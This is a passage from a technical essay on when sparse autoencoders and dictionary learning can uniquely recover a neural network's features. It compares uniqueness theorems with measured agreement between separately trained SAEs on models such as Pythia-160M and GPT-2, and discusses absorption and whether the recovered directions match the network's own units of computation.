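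*On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) proved an early theorem of this kind. It requires that the spark exceed $2k$, that every set of $k$ directions have at least $k+1$ samples, and that no other $k$-dimensional subspace contain $k+1$ samples. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2019) objects that the last condition comes close to assuming uniqueness, since it rules out most alternative dictionaries by assumption. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) removed this condition and allows the alternative to be any dictionary with the same number of directions and the same $k$.

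The theorems differ in how many samples they require. Here $T = \binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ features.

| Result | Sufficient samples | Example with $n=5$, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues, with the extra condition | $(k+1)\,T$ | 30 |
| Hillar and Sommer, random feature values | $(k+1)\,T$ | 30 |
| Hillar and Sommer, worst case | $k\,T^2$ | 200 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, worst case | $n(k-1)\,T + n$ | 55 |

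For random values, uniqueness holds with probability one, but it can fail when samples are badly placed. Cohen and Gillis construct nine points in three dimensions, three on each of three planes, that two different dictionaries explain equally well. With four points on each plane, no two on the same line through the origin, the counting argument in step 1 rules out a second dictionary.

These sample sizes are unattainable for a language model. An SAE with 4,096 latents and $k = 40$ has about $3 \times 10^{96}$ possible active sets, and no corpus could contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

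### Fewer active sets, and noise

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that most of these sets are unnecessary. Its result instead uses the singleton intersection property, which holds when, for each feature, the observed active sets containing it have only that feature in common. For example, we can arrange the features in a circle and use only the $n$ runs of $k$ consecutive features. If $k = \sqrt n$, we can instead arrange them in a square grid and use its rows and columns, since each feature is the only one in both its row and its column. For 4,096 features and $k = 64$, this takes 128 active sets.

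The number of samples needed within each set is still enormous, because the proof must cover alternative solutions that assign the samples to different sets. In simulations with small dictionaries, a small fraction of the guaranteed number was almost always enough. Garfinkle and Hillar prove only that their conditions are sufficient, so the true requirement could be much lower. For dictionaries with no more features than dimensions, Cohen and Gillis prove that a number of samples proportional to $n$ is enough if a fixed fraction of the feature values is zero.

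Garfinkle and Hillar also relax the spark condition. They require linear independence only among the columns in the union of any two observed active sets. Their example has six directions in five dimensions, the five coordinate axes and $(1,0,1,0,1)$. The last direction is the sum of three others, so the spark is 4, too low for $k = 2$. But if only neighbouring pairs in a circular order are ever active together, no two of those pairs together contain all four dependent columns, and the directions are still unique.

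Their theorem also allows for noise. If two dictionaries both reconstruct every sample to within a small enough error $\varepsilon$, their directions differ by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. The 2004 ICA theorem has no such bound. If a rival dictionary has slightly more directions than the true one, it still contains most of the true directions. In the grid example, a rival with 4,106 directions must contain at least 4,086 of the 4,096 true ones, up to the same error.

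Some limit on the rival dictionary's size is unavoidable, because a dictionary with a separate direction for every sample would make all the data 1-sparse. In ICA, independence excludes such rivals without any limit on their size.

### When two SAEs must agree

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* adapts these theorems to SAEs. Because nobody knows a network's true features, it studies whether two SAEs trained separately on the same data agree. It defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if some reordering and change of signs brings the two dictionaries' directions within a tolerance $\epsilon_D$ of each other, and their codes (the lists of latent values) within $\epsilon_z$. The definition is meaningful only for small tolerances, since two dictionaries of unit-length directions always agree within some tolerance.

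Agreement on the dictionary doesn't guarantee agreement on the codes. The paper proves this with a dictionary that contains too many directions in one plane. A simple case has directions along $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, with $k = 2$. We can write the activation vector $(1,1)$ as

$$(1,0) + (0,1) \qquad\text{or as}\qquad \tfrac13(2,1) + \tfrac13(1,2),$$

so two encoders can reconstruct it equally well with no active latent in common. In the general proof, all the directions lie in one $k$-dimensional subspace. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that training produces them.

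To exclude them, the paper requires an approximate restricted isometry property. For a dictionary $D$ and some $\delta < 1$,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

must hold for every $z$ whose non-zero entries lie in the union of two observed active sets. This is a quantitative version of the relaxed spark condition, because the lower bound prevents the columns in each union from cancelling. Checking the spark of a matrix is NP-hard, but we can test this property on the active sets that an SAE actually uses.

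The theorem also needs two conditions on the codes:

- Sufficient richness requires that, for every latent, two observed active sets have only that latent in common. It is stricter than the singleton intersection property, which may use more than two sets. The paper's version also asks for disjoint sets containing any two given latents, but a later check in the proof assistant Lean showed that the proof doesn't need this.
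- Sufficient diversity requires the values within each active set to vary in all $k$ dimensions. While preparing the Lean proof, the researchers found that their original version of this condition was too weak, and replaced it. Latents that are only ever on or off violate it, although ICA can handle such features.

Under these conditions, the proof follows the argument about planes, with a tolerance at each step. It matches each active set of one SAE with a set of the other that spans nearly the same subspace, then finds individual directions where subspaces intersect. If both SAEs reconstruct every activation vector to within $\varepsilon$, matched directions differ by at most

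$$2\Big(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\Big)\,\frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}},$$

where $\alpha$ depends only on $\delta$, and $\zeta$ measures how varied the codes are. The difference between the codes is also proportional to $\varepsilon$.

The theorem applies only when $\varepsilon$ is very small. For $k = 40$, it requires $\varepsilon \le \zeta/152$ even when $\delta = 0$. Since $\zeta$ can't exceed the length of the shortest code in the sample it describes, the error must be below about 0.7% of the length of an activation vector. The paper's own SAEs for the language model Pythia-160M have errors of around 40%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they agree.

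### Measured stability

Three variants modify the standard TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest latent values. AbsTopK allows negative latents. The iSAE adds a penalty on overlap between directions that are likely to be active together. The iSAE-ME also replaces the one-step encoder with one that revises its code over five steps.

They trained each version several times with different random seeds, using 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions. The table compares pairs of runs. The first number is the average absolute cosine similarity of matched directions. The second is the overlap of the active sets, meaning the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one.

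| SAE | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (vision model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.52 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.52 |
| iSAE | 0.93 / 0.49 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.85 / 0.59 |
| iSAE-ME | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.38 | 0.81 / 0.36 |

On synthetic data with random directions, the combined changes make separate runs almost identical. The AbsTopK row shows that the encoder was the bottleneck, because a slower search algorithm using the same learned dictionaries raised the overlap of active sets from 0.49 to 0.91.

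On real activations, most of the gain in direction similarity comes from allowing negative values. The best similarity for Pythia-160M, 0.87, still corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees. The overlap penalty improved the agreement of active sets in DINOv2 but reduced it in Pythia-160M. The five-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error in both models but also the least agreement. We might expect the opposite from the theorem's error bound. The researchers attribute this to optimisation difficulties, but it could also mean that real activations don't have a single sparse description of this size.

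The penalty did make the learned directions overlap less. For unit-length directions, the paper's measure of overlap is the sum of each direction's squared cosines with the others in a set, averaged over the set. This should be about $79/768 = 0.10$ for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. In Pythia-160M, the penalty lowered it from 0.18 to 0.11, so jointly active directions in the iSAE overlap little more than random ones. Overlap is therefore unlikely to explain most of the remaining disagreement.

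### How sparse the features must be

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when the best possible SAE recovers known features. Their features are independent, as in the toy model, and their SAE uses the same matrix for encoding and decoding, with no bias vector or sparsity penalty. They prove that as the activation probability $p$ approaches zero, the transpose of $A$ becomes an optimal encoder and recovers the features. With exactly $n$ latents, it is also the only optimum, apart from reordering the latents.

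At higher $p$, the SAE can have the right directions and still give the wrong values. In one example, the features have values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two have opposite directions. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature no longer has the largest value. In another, three features with values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 form a triangle, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

Recovery is exact only in the limit, but errors gradually become rarer as we approach it. They occur when overlapping features are active together. At $p = 0.05$, this happens on about 5% of the inputs that activate a triangle.

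A more serious restriction is that no two feature directions may have a positive inner product. At most $2m$ directions in $m$ dimensions can satisfy this, so the recovery theorem covers no more than 1,536 features in a layer of 768 dimensions. This restriction excludes even the pentagon, whose neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. ICA's uniqueness theorem has neither restriction, because it concerns the distribution of the data rather than the optimum of a particular SAE.

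### The two routes compared

| | Independence (ICA) | Sparsity (dictionary learning) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values $s$ | Independent, none Gaussian | At most $k$ active, in varied sets and with varied values |
| Directions $A$ | No two on the same line | Any $2k$ linearly independent, or at least those in the union of two observed active sets |
| Rival descriptions | Any number of independent, non-Gaussian features | A limited number of directions, with at most $k$ active |
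| Noise | Gaussian and independent of the features, of any size | Any form, but small |
| What is unique | Directions, and sometimes the distributions of the features | Directions and the feature values on each input |
| Approximate fit | No bound on how far the directions can move | Error in the directions proportional to the reconstruction error |

A strict limit on the number of active features contradicts independence, but sparse independent features nearly satisfy both sets of assumptions. If each of 7,680 features is active with probability $p = 0.01$, about 77 are active on average, and more than 120 are active on only about two inputs in a million. Uniqueness with $k = 120$ active features requires a spark above 240, and generic directions in 768 dimensions have a spark of 769.

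### Dependence that sparsity does not remove

Sparsity can still give uniqueness under some kinds of dependence that make ICA fail. Two features that share a topic satisfy richness if they also occur apart. Mutually exclusive features, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", also satisfy it, since richness never requires any particular pair to be active together.

A child feature that never occurs without its parent violates richness, however. Every active set that contains "dog" also contains "animal", so no two of these sets, or any larger number, can have only "dog" in common. This isn't just a weakness of the proof. Let $a$ and $b$ be the directions of "animal" and "dog", with values $s_1$ and $s_2$. For any number $t$,

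$$s_1 a + s_2 b = (s_1 - t s_2)\,a + s_2\,(b + t a).$$

Animals other than dogs fix the animal direction $a$, but the dog direction can be $b + ta$ for any $t$. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the animal and dog activations, both descriptions use the same number of active features unless $s_1 - ts_2$ is zero. Requiring non-negative activations doesn't remove this ambiguity, because they stay non-negative for every negative $t$. The cosine and sine coordinates of a weekday circle are even harder to separate, because the two are nearly always active together and neither direction is fixed.

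If the two features always have equal values on dogs, choosing $t = 1$ makes the parent's term zero on dogs, which is absorption. The resulting latents are never active together, so they can satisfy richness even though the original features can't. Two SAEs could therefore meet every condition of the stability theorem and agree closely because both have absorbed the parent.

A feature that is active on every input prevents every other feature from satisfying richness, because it belongs to every active set. If its value never changes, an SAE can move it into the constant vector. If its value varies, we can add any multiple of its direction to any other feature's direction and adjust its own value to compensate, without changing the data or making any other feature active.

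## From unique directions to a canonical feature basis

Suppose a layer meets every premise of the uniqueness argument, so that exactly one set of independent, non-Gaussian features explains its activations. To use these features as a canonical basis, we would also need to find their directions from a finite sample, tell which of them are active on a given input, and know that the network computes with them, none of which the uniqueness theorems guarantee.

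### Reading the feature values

As the colour example showed, knowing $A$ isn't enough to recover the feature values from $h$ when $n > m$. With the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, raising $s_1$ and $s_2$ by 1 and lowering $s_3$ by 1 leaves $h$ unchanged. If the features can only be on or off and $h = (1,1)$, then either $s_1$ and $s_2$ are both active or only $s_3$ is.

If the features are independent, we can at least calculate the odds. With $p = 0.05$ for each feature,

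$$\frac{P(\text{only } s_3 \text{ active})}{P(\text{only } s_1 \text{ and } s_2 \text{ active})} = \frac{p(1-p)^2}{p^2(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p} = 19.$$

A decoder that always chooses the single feature is therefore right on 95% of these inputs, and no decoder can do better.

The explanation with the fewest active features isn't always the most probable. If $s_3$ is active on only one input in 500 and the other two features are as before, the odds for $s_3$ alone fall to 0.72, so $s_1$ and $s_2$ together become the better guess. Two explanations can also be equally sparse. Suppose active features take values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the toy model, and $h = (0.3, 0.7)$. Then $s_1 = 0.3$ and $s_2 = 0.7$ fit the data, but so do $s_3 = 0.3$ and $s_2 = 0.4$. With $p = 0.05$ for all three features, each explanation has a probability of 49.6%, and the remaining probability is that all three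 are active. Penalizing the size of the values would always favor $s_3$ and $s_2$.

This ambiguity is worst where several directions lie in a small subspace. With generic directions in many dimensions, sparse feature values are usually recoverable, but recovery depends on the decoder. For example, suppose a 768-dimensional space holds 7,680 on-or-off features with random directions of length 1, and 77 features are active. If we measure each feature by the inner product of $h$ with its direction, interference has a standard deviation of about 0.32. About 430 inactive features would then measure above 0.5, compared with 73 of the active ones. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, derives a width at which such measurements are reliable. Without noise, about 8,800 dimensions would be enough to keep every error below 0.5 with 99% probability.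 Vompa argues that standard SAE encoders have the same limits as these one-step measurements.

A decoder that searches for a sparse solution separately for each input needs far fewer dimensions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that, in small synthetic problems, such a search starts to succeed at roughly $m = 2k\ln(n/k)$ dimensions when $k$ features are active. If that rule holds at this larger size, the example needs about 710 dimensions, slightly fewer than the 768 it has.

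### Dependence after observation

Independent features stop being independent once we know the activation vector $h$. Before that, learning that $s_1$ is active gives us no information about $s_2$. But if $h = (1,1)$ in the on-or-off example, either $s_1$ and $s_2$ are active and $s_3$ is inactive, or $s_3$ is active and the other two are inactive. The features' contributions must sum to $h$, so evidence for one explanation is evidence against the other.

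SAE outputs therefore need not be independent even if the ICA model is exactly true. An ideal decoder would know $A$ and always return the most probable explanation. With $p = 0.05$, it would report $s_1$ and $s_2$ on 4.8% of inputs each, slightly less often than they occur. If these reports were independent, they would coincide on about one input in 440, but they coincide only when all three features are active, which happens on one input in 8,000. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would conclude that $s_1$ and $s_2$ tend to exclude each other.

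The decoder could restore independence by choosing $s_1$ and $s_2$ on a random 5% of the inputs with $h = (1,1)$. Its outputs would then have the same joint distribution as the true features, but it would be wrong on 9.5% of those inputs instead of 5%. The most accurate values for single inputs can therefore have the wrong statistics over the corpus. This is another reason not to infer that features are dependent from the co-activation of SAE latents.

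### Finding the directions

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also separated reading the feature values from learning $A$. They generated data from random directions, with between 50 and 10,000 features and ten active at a time. They scored each method by matching its estimated features with the true ones and averaging the correlations between their values.

One method used the true directions and estimated only the values. For each input it ran FISTA, an iterative algorithm that minimises the sparse-coding objective with $A$ fixed. Its estimates had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true values at every size tested, and at least 0.83 on combinations of features left out of the training data.

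The methods that had to learn the directions did much worse. Classical dictionary learning, with FISTA estimating the feature values, worked well up to about 500 features, but its correlation fell to about 0.3 at 10,000. Even with 100 features in 47 dimensions, SAEs with ReLU or TopK encoders levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 with 100,000 training inputs, while dictionary learning reached 0.98 with 1,000.

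Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder or the directions were at fault by keeping each SAE's directions and replacing its encoder with FISTA. This barely helped most SAEs, so they concluded that the directions were the main problem. At 5,000 features, the learned directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. A TopK SAE activated the right number of latents at that size, but only about 3% of them matched features that were really active.

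The TopK SAE with 100 features is an exception. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. FISTA achieved a correlation of about 0.87 using the SAE's directions, while the SAE's own encoder stayed below 0.5, so the encoder seems to have been the weaker part.

The failures at 5,000 and 10,000 features are also less informative than they look, because these runs used only 5,000 training inputs. A dictionary that large could contain a separate direction for every input. At 10,000 features, each feature was also active on only about five inputs. With so small a sample, searching for sparse reconstructions does not favour the true directions, however well the method is optimised.

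Nobody can measure the error in the directions on real activations, so the researchers compared how accurately simple classifiers could label texts. Across eight datasets, classifiers using dictionary-learning codes for Gemma 2 2B were right 95.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% for TopK SAE codes and 95.6% for the raw activations. This practical gain is small, and it doesn't show whether the directions are correct.

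### Agreement between training runs

On real activations, we can still check whether separately trained SAEs learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random initial weights. They paired the latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one matching, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They called a latent shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

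Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should report this kind of agreement as a standard measure. They matched decoder directions only and averaged the absolute cosines of all the pairs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 activations for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction whose cosine with that latent's direction was at least 0.7.

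| Study | Network | Latents per SAE | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% of latents shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% of latents shared |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average cosine of 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52% of latents recur in at least 95% of runs, 10% in at most 5% |

The two results for Pythia-160M don't contradict each other. Song and colleagues used dictionaries half as large, took activations from a different part of the network, ignored the encoder directions, and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. A cosine of 0.7 is also a lenient standard, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees.

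Rare latents agree less across runs than frequent ones do. In the SAEs of Song and colleagues, the average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had descriptions that predicted their activity well, so a single run can miss interpretable features that another run finds.

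The studies disagree about which kind of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with a penalty on the size of their latents than between TopK SAEs, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same. Song and colleagues found the reverse, perhaps partly because they averaged over every latent, including the many in their standard SAEs that were almost never active. More stable SAEs can also be less accurate. In the GPT-2 experiments, SAEs with the size penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with a similar number of active latents.

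Gerasimov and colleagues also found that 39% of automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable latents. Although the unstable latents' individual directions changed from run to run, together they spanned nearly the same subspace each time. The researchers suggest that many unstable latents are different choices of axes within a shared region.

They reproduced this in synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, eight of them active at a time. Twenty of the directions lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time.

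### SAEs of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a complete list of indivisible features by SAE stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. If a latent from the larger SAE had no close counterpart in the smaller one, adding it usually reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE had missed something. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", but the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. Other latents duplicated information already in the smaller SAE and improved the reconstruction only if they replaced the corresponding latents there.

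Leask and colleagues then trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of another SAE. It described 49,152 directions using 2,304 new ones, with about four active for each. The latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, split into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other topics. They conclude that the latents of large SAEs are often composites, and that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of atomic features.

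The stitching results are good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The meta-SAE results are harder to interpret. The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Also, a feature can be atomic even if its direction resembles those of related features. In the word experiment of Prieto and colleagues, every word was a separate feature by construction, but related words had similar directions, so a meta-SAE could probably decompose those directions too.

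### Why SAEs disagree

An SAE might fail to find a stable set of directions for four reasons. The data might leave the directions undetermined even though the linear model is true. The model might be false, so that there are no correct directions. The SAE's loss might be lower at directions other than the ones ICA would identify. Or training might stop before reaching the lowest loss.

The size penalty can give the wrong directions a lower loss than the right ones, even when the ICA model is exactly true. Leask and colleagues illustrate the general idea with coloured shapes. A small SAE can use three latents for colours and three for shapes, but a larger one can reduce the number of active latents by using a separate latent for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square".

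A smaller example has two independent on-or-off features, "blue" and "square", with perpendicular directions of length 1. The uniqueness theorem singles out these two directions. When both features are active, two separate latents have a total activity of 2. If the SAE has room for a "blue square" latent, that latent points halfway between them and needs a value of only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. A one-layer ReLU encoder can make this substitution exactly, by using

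$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1), \qquad \sqrt2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1).$$

This SAE reconstructs the data perfectly with a lower penalty than the ICA solution, so neither more data nor better training would lead it to that solution. Independence would rule out the three latents, because no two of them are ever active together.

The table sorts the experiments by which explanations they leave open.

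| Experiment | Directions undetermined | Model false | Loss favours other directions | Training falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues: standard SAE on synthetic data | Excluded | Excluded | Open | Open |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues: 100 features | Excluded | Excluded | Open | Open |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues: 5,000 features or more | Open, with so few inputs | Excluded | Open | Open |
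| Gerasimov and colleagues: 20 directions in a plane | Doubtful | Excluded | Open | Open |
| All the studies of real activations | Open | Open | Open | Open |

When an SAE fails to recover the true features from synthetic data, a false model cannot be the reason, because the researchers generated the data from that model. Song and colleagues can also rule out undetermined directions in their test with 16 features in eight dimensions. A standard SAE matched the true directions with an average cosine of only 0.63, but a TopK SAE reached 0.97 on the same data. In the experiment with 100 features, classical dictionary learning provides the same evidence that the data determine the directions.

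The case of the 20 directions in a plane is less clear. If each feature had been active independently on 8% of inputs, the 2004 ICA theorem would have guaranteed that all 100 directions were unique. The theorems based on sparsity don't guarantee this, because three directions in one plane are enough to lower the spark to 3. The SAEs may therefore have been unstable because sparse reconstruction uses too little of the information in the data.

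Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the SAE loss, which is nonconvex and so has many local optima. This explains how two runs can end in different places, but the loss would be nonconvex under any of the four explanations. They also found that overlap grows with training time, so some of the disagreement comes from stopping early. But longer training alone doesn't remove all of it. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

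A sharper test on synthetic data would start the SAE at the true directions. If training moved away from them and the loss fell, the problem would be the loss function. If training stayed there, at a lower loss than random starts achieve, the problem would be the optimisation. For real activations, equal losses in two runs with different dictionaries would show that the loss can't be used to choose between them, but not whether either is correct.

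Agreement between runs is also an unreliable sign that they have found the true features. Song and colleagues gave TopK SAEs 160 latents for 80 true features. Each run contained close matches for the true directions, with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77 because their surplus latents differed. Conversely, runs can agree because they all make the same mistake, as with absorption.

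### Structure in the data and units of computation

A unique and stable decomposition could still describe the texts rather than the network. Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argue in their essay *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) that decomposing a layer's activations in isolation tends to pick up patterns in the activations that need not be the variables the model uses in its computations.

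ICA is open to this objection even when all its premises hold. Suppose a layer represents formality along $a_1$ and politeness along $a_2$, and the next layer reads the two separately. On a corpus where formality and politeness vary independently, ICA returns $a_1$ and $a_2$. Now take a corpus of business letters in which writing to a customer raises both by 1, and apologising raises only politeness by 1. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ record whether a letter does these things, and the two are independent, then

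$$h = r_1(a_1 + a_2) + r_2\,a_2.$$

ICA now returns $a_1 + a_2$ and $a_2$. Each pair of directions is unique for its corpus, but the two pairs differ even though the network's weights are the same. "Addressed to a customer" is a real property of the letters, but no later layer has to use it as a single feature. Adding the same independent features to both corpora would make the example overcomplete without changing the result.

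ICA can also divide features more finely than the network does. If every later layer uses only the sum $s_1 + s_2$, ICA will still separate $s_1$ from $s_2$.

There are several possible replies:

- Training fits the later layers to the same kind of text, so they have some reason to use directions that vary independently in it. This is plausible but far from guaranteed, since the networks in the word experiment took advantage of the dependence between words instead.
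- A researcher could keep only the directions that ICA finds on several corpora. In the example, $a_2$ would pass this test and $a_1 + a_2$ would fail it.
- Other methods take the computation into account directly. Shi and colleagues describe transcoders, which reproduce what a part of the network computes from its input, and parameter decomposition, which splits the trained weights into components. The ICA uniqueness theorem doesn't carry over to these methods.
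- Some applications may not need the network's own units. Paulo and Belrose regard SAE features as a pragmatically useful decomposition, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

Shi and colleagues stress that people may be able to describe a feature well even if the network doesn't use it. They cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and also got high-scoring descriptions, although few of the latents recurred between runs.

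The strongest claims on the scale that Shi and colleagues propose require an intervention: changing a feature and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. Gerasimov and colleagues intervened on groups of latents. They replaced GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, left out some of the latents, and measured the change in next-token loss. Leaving out stable latents increased the loss much more than leaving out four times as many unstable ones, even though the unstable group was active more often in total. So the network depends more on what the stable latents represent. But removing a group of latents tests the subspace they span, and another set of directions spanning the same subspace could give the same result.

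To test the directions, we need an edit for which rival descriptions predict different results. In the earlier example with animals and dogs, the only activation vectors were $0$, $a$ and $a+b$. Removing "dog" from a dog token means subtracting $b$ if the features are "animal" and "dog", and subtracting $a+b$ if they are "animal but not dog" and "dog". The first edit leaves $a$, the ordinary activation vector for another animal, and the second leaves $0$, the ordinary activation vector for no animal. Both descriptions correctly predict the network's response to these vectors.

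Subtracting $a$ from a dog token is more informative, because it leaves $b$ alone, which never occurs in the data. If the later layers then stop responding to the token as an animal but still respond to it as a dog, they read $a$ separately, which favours "animal" and "dog". Chanin and colleagues ran this kind of experiment when they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent for "short". However, because $b$ never occurred alone during training, the network's response to it may differ from how it processes ordinary text.
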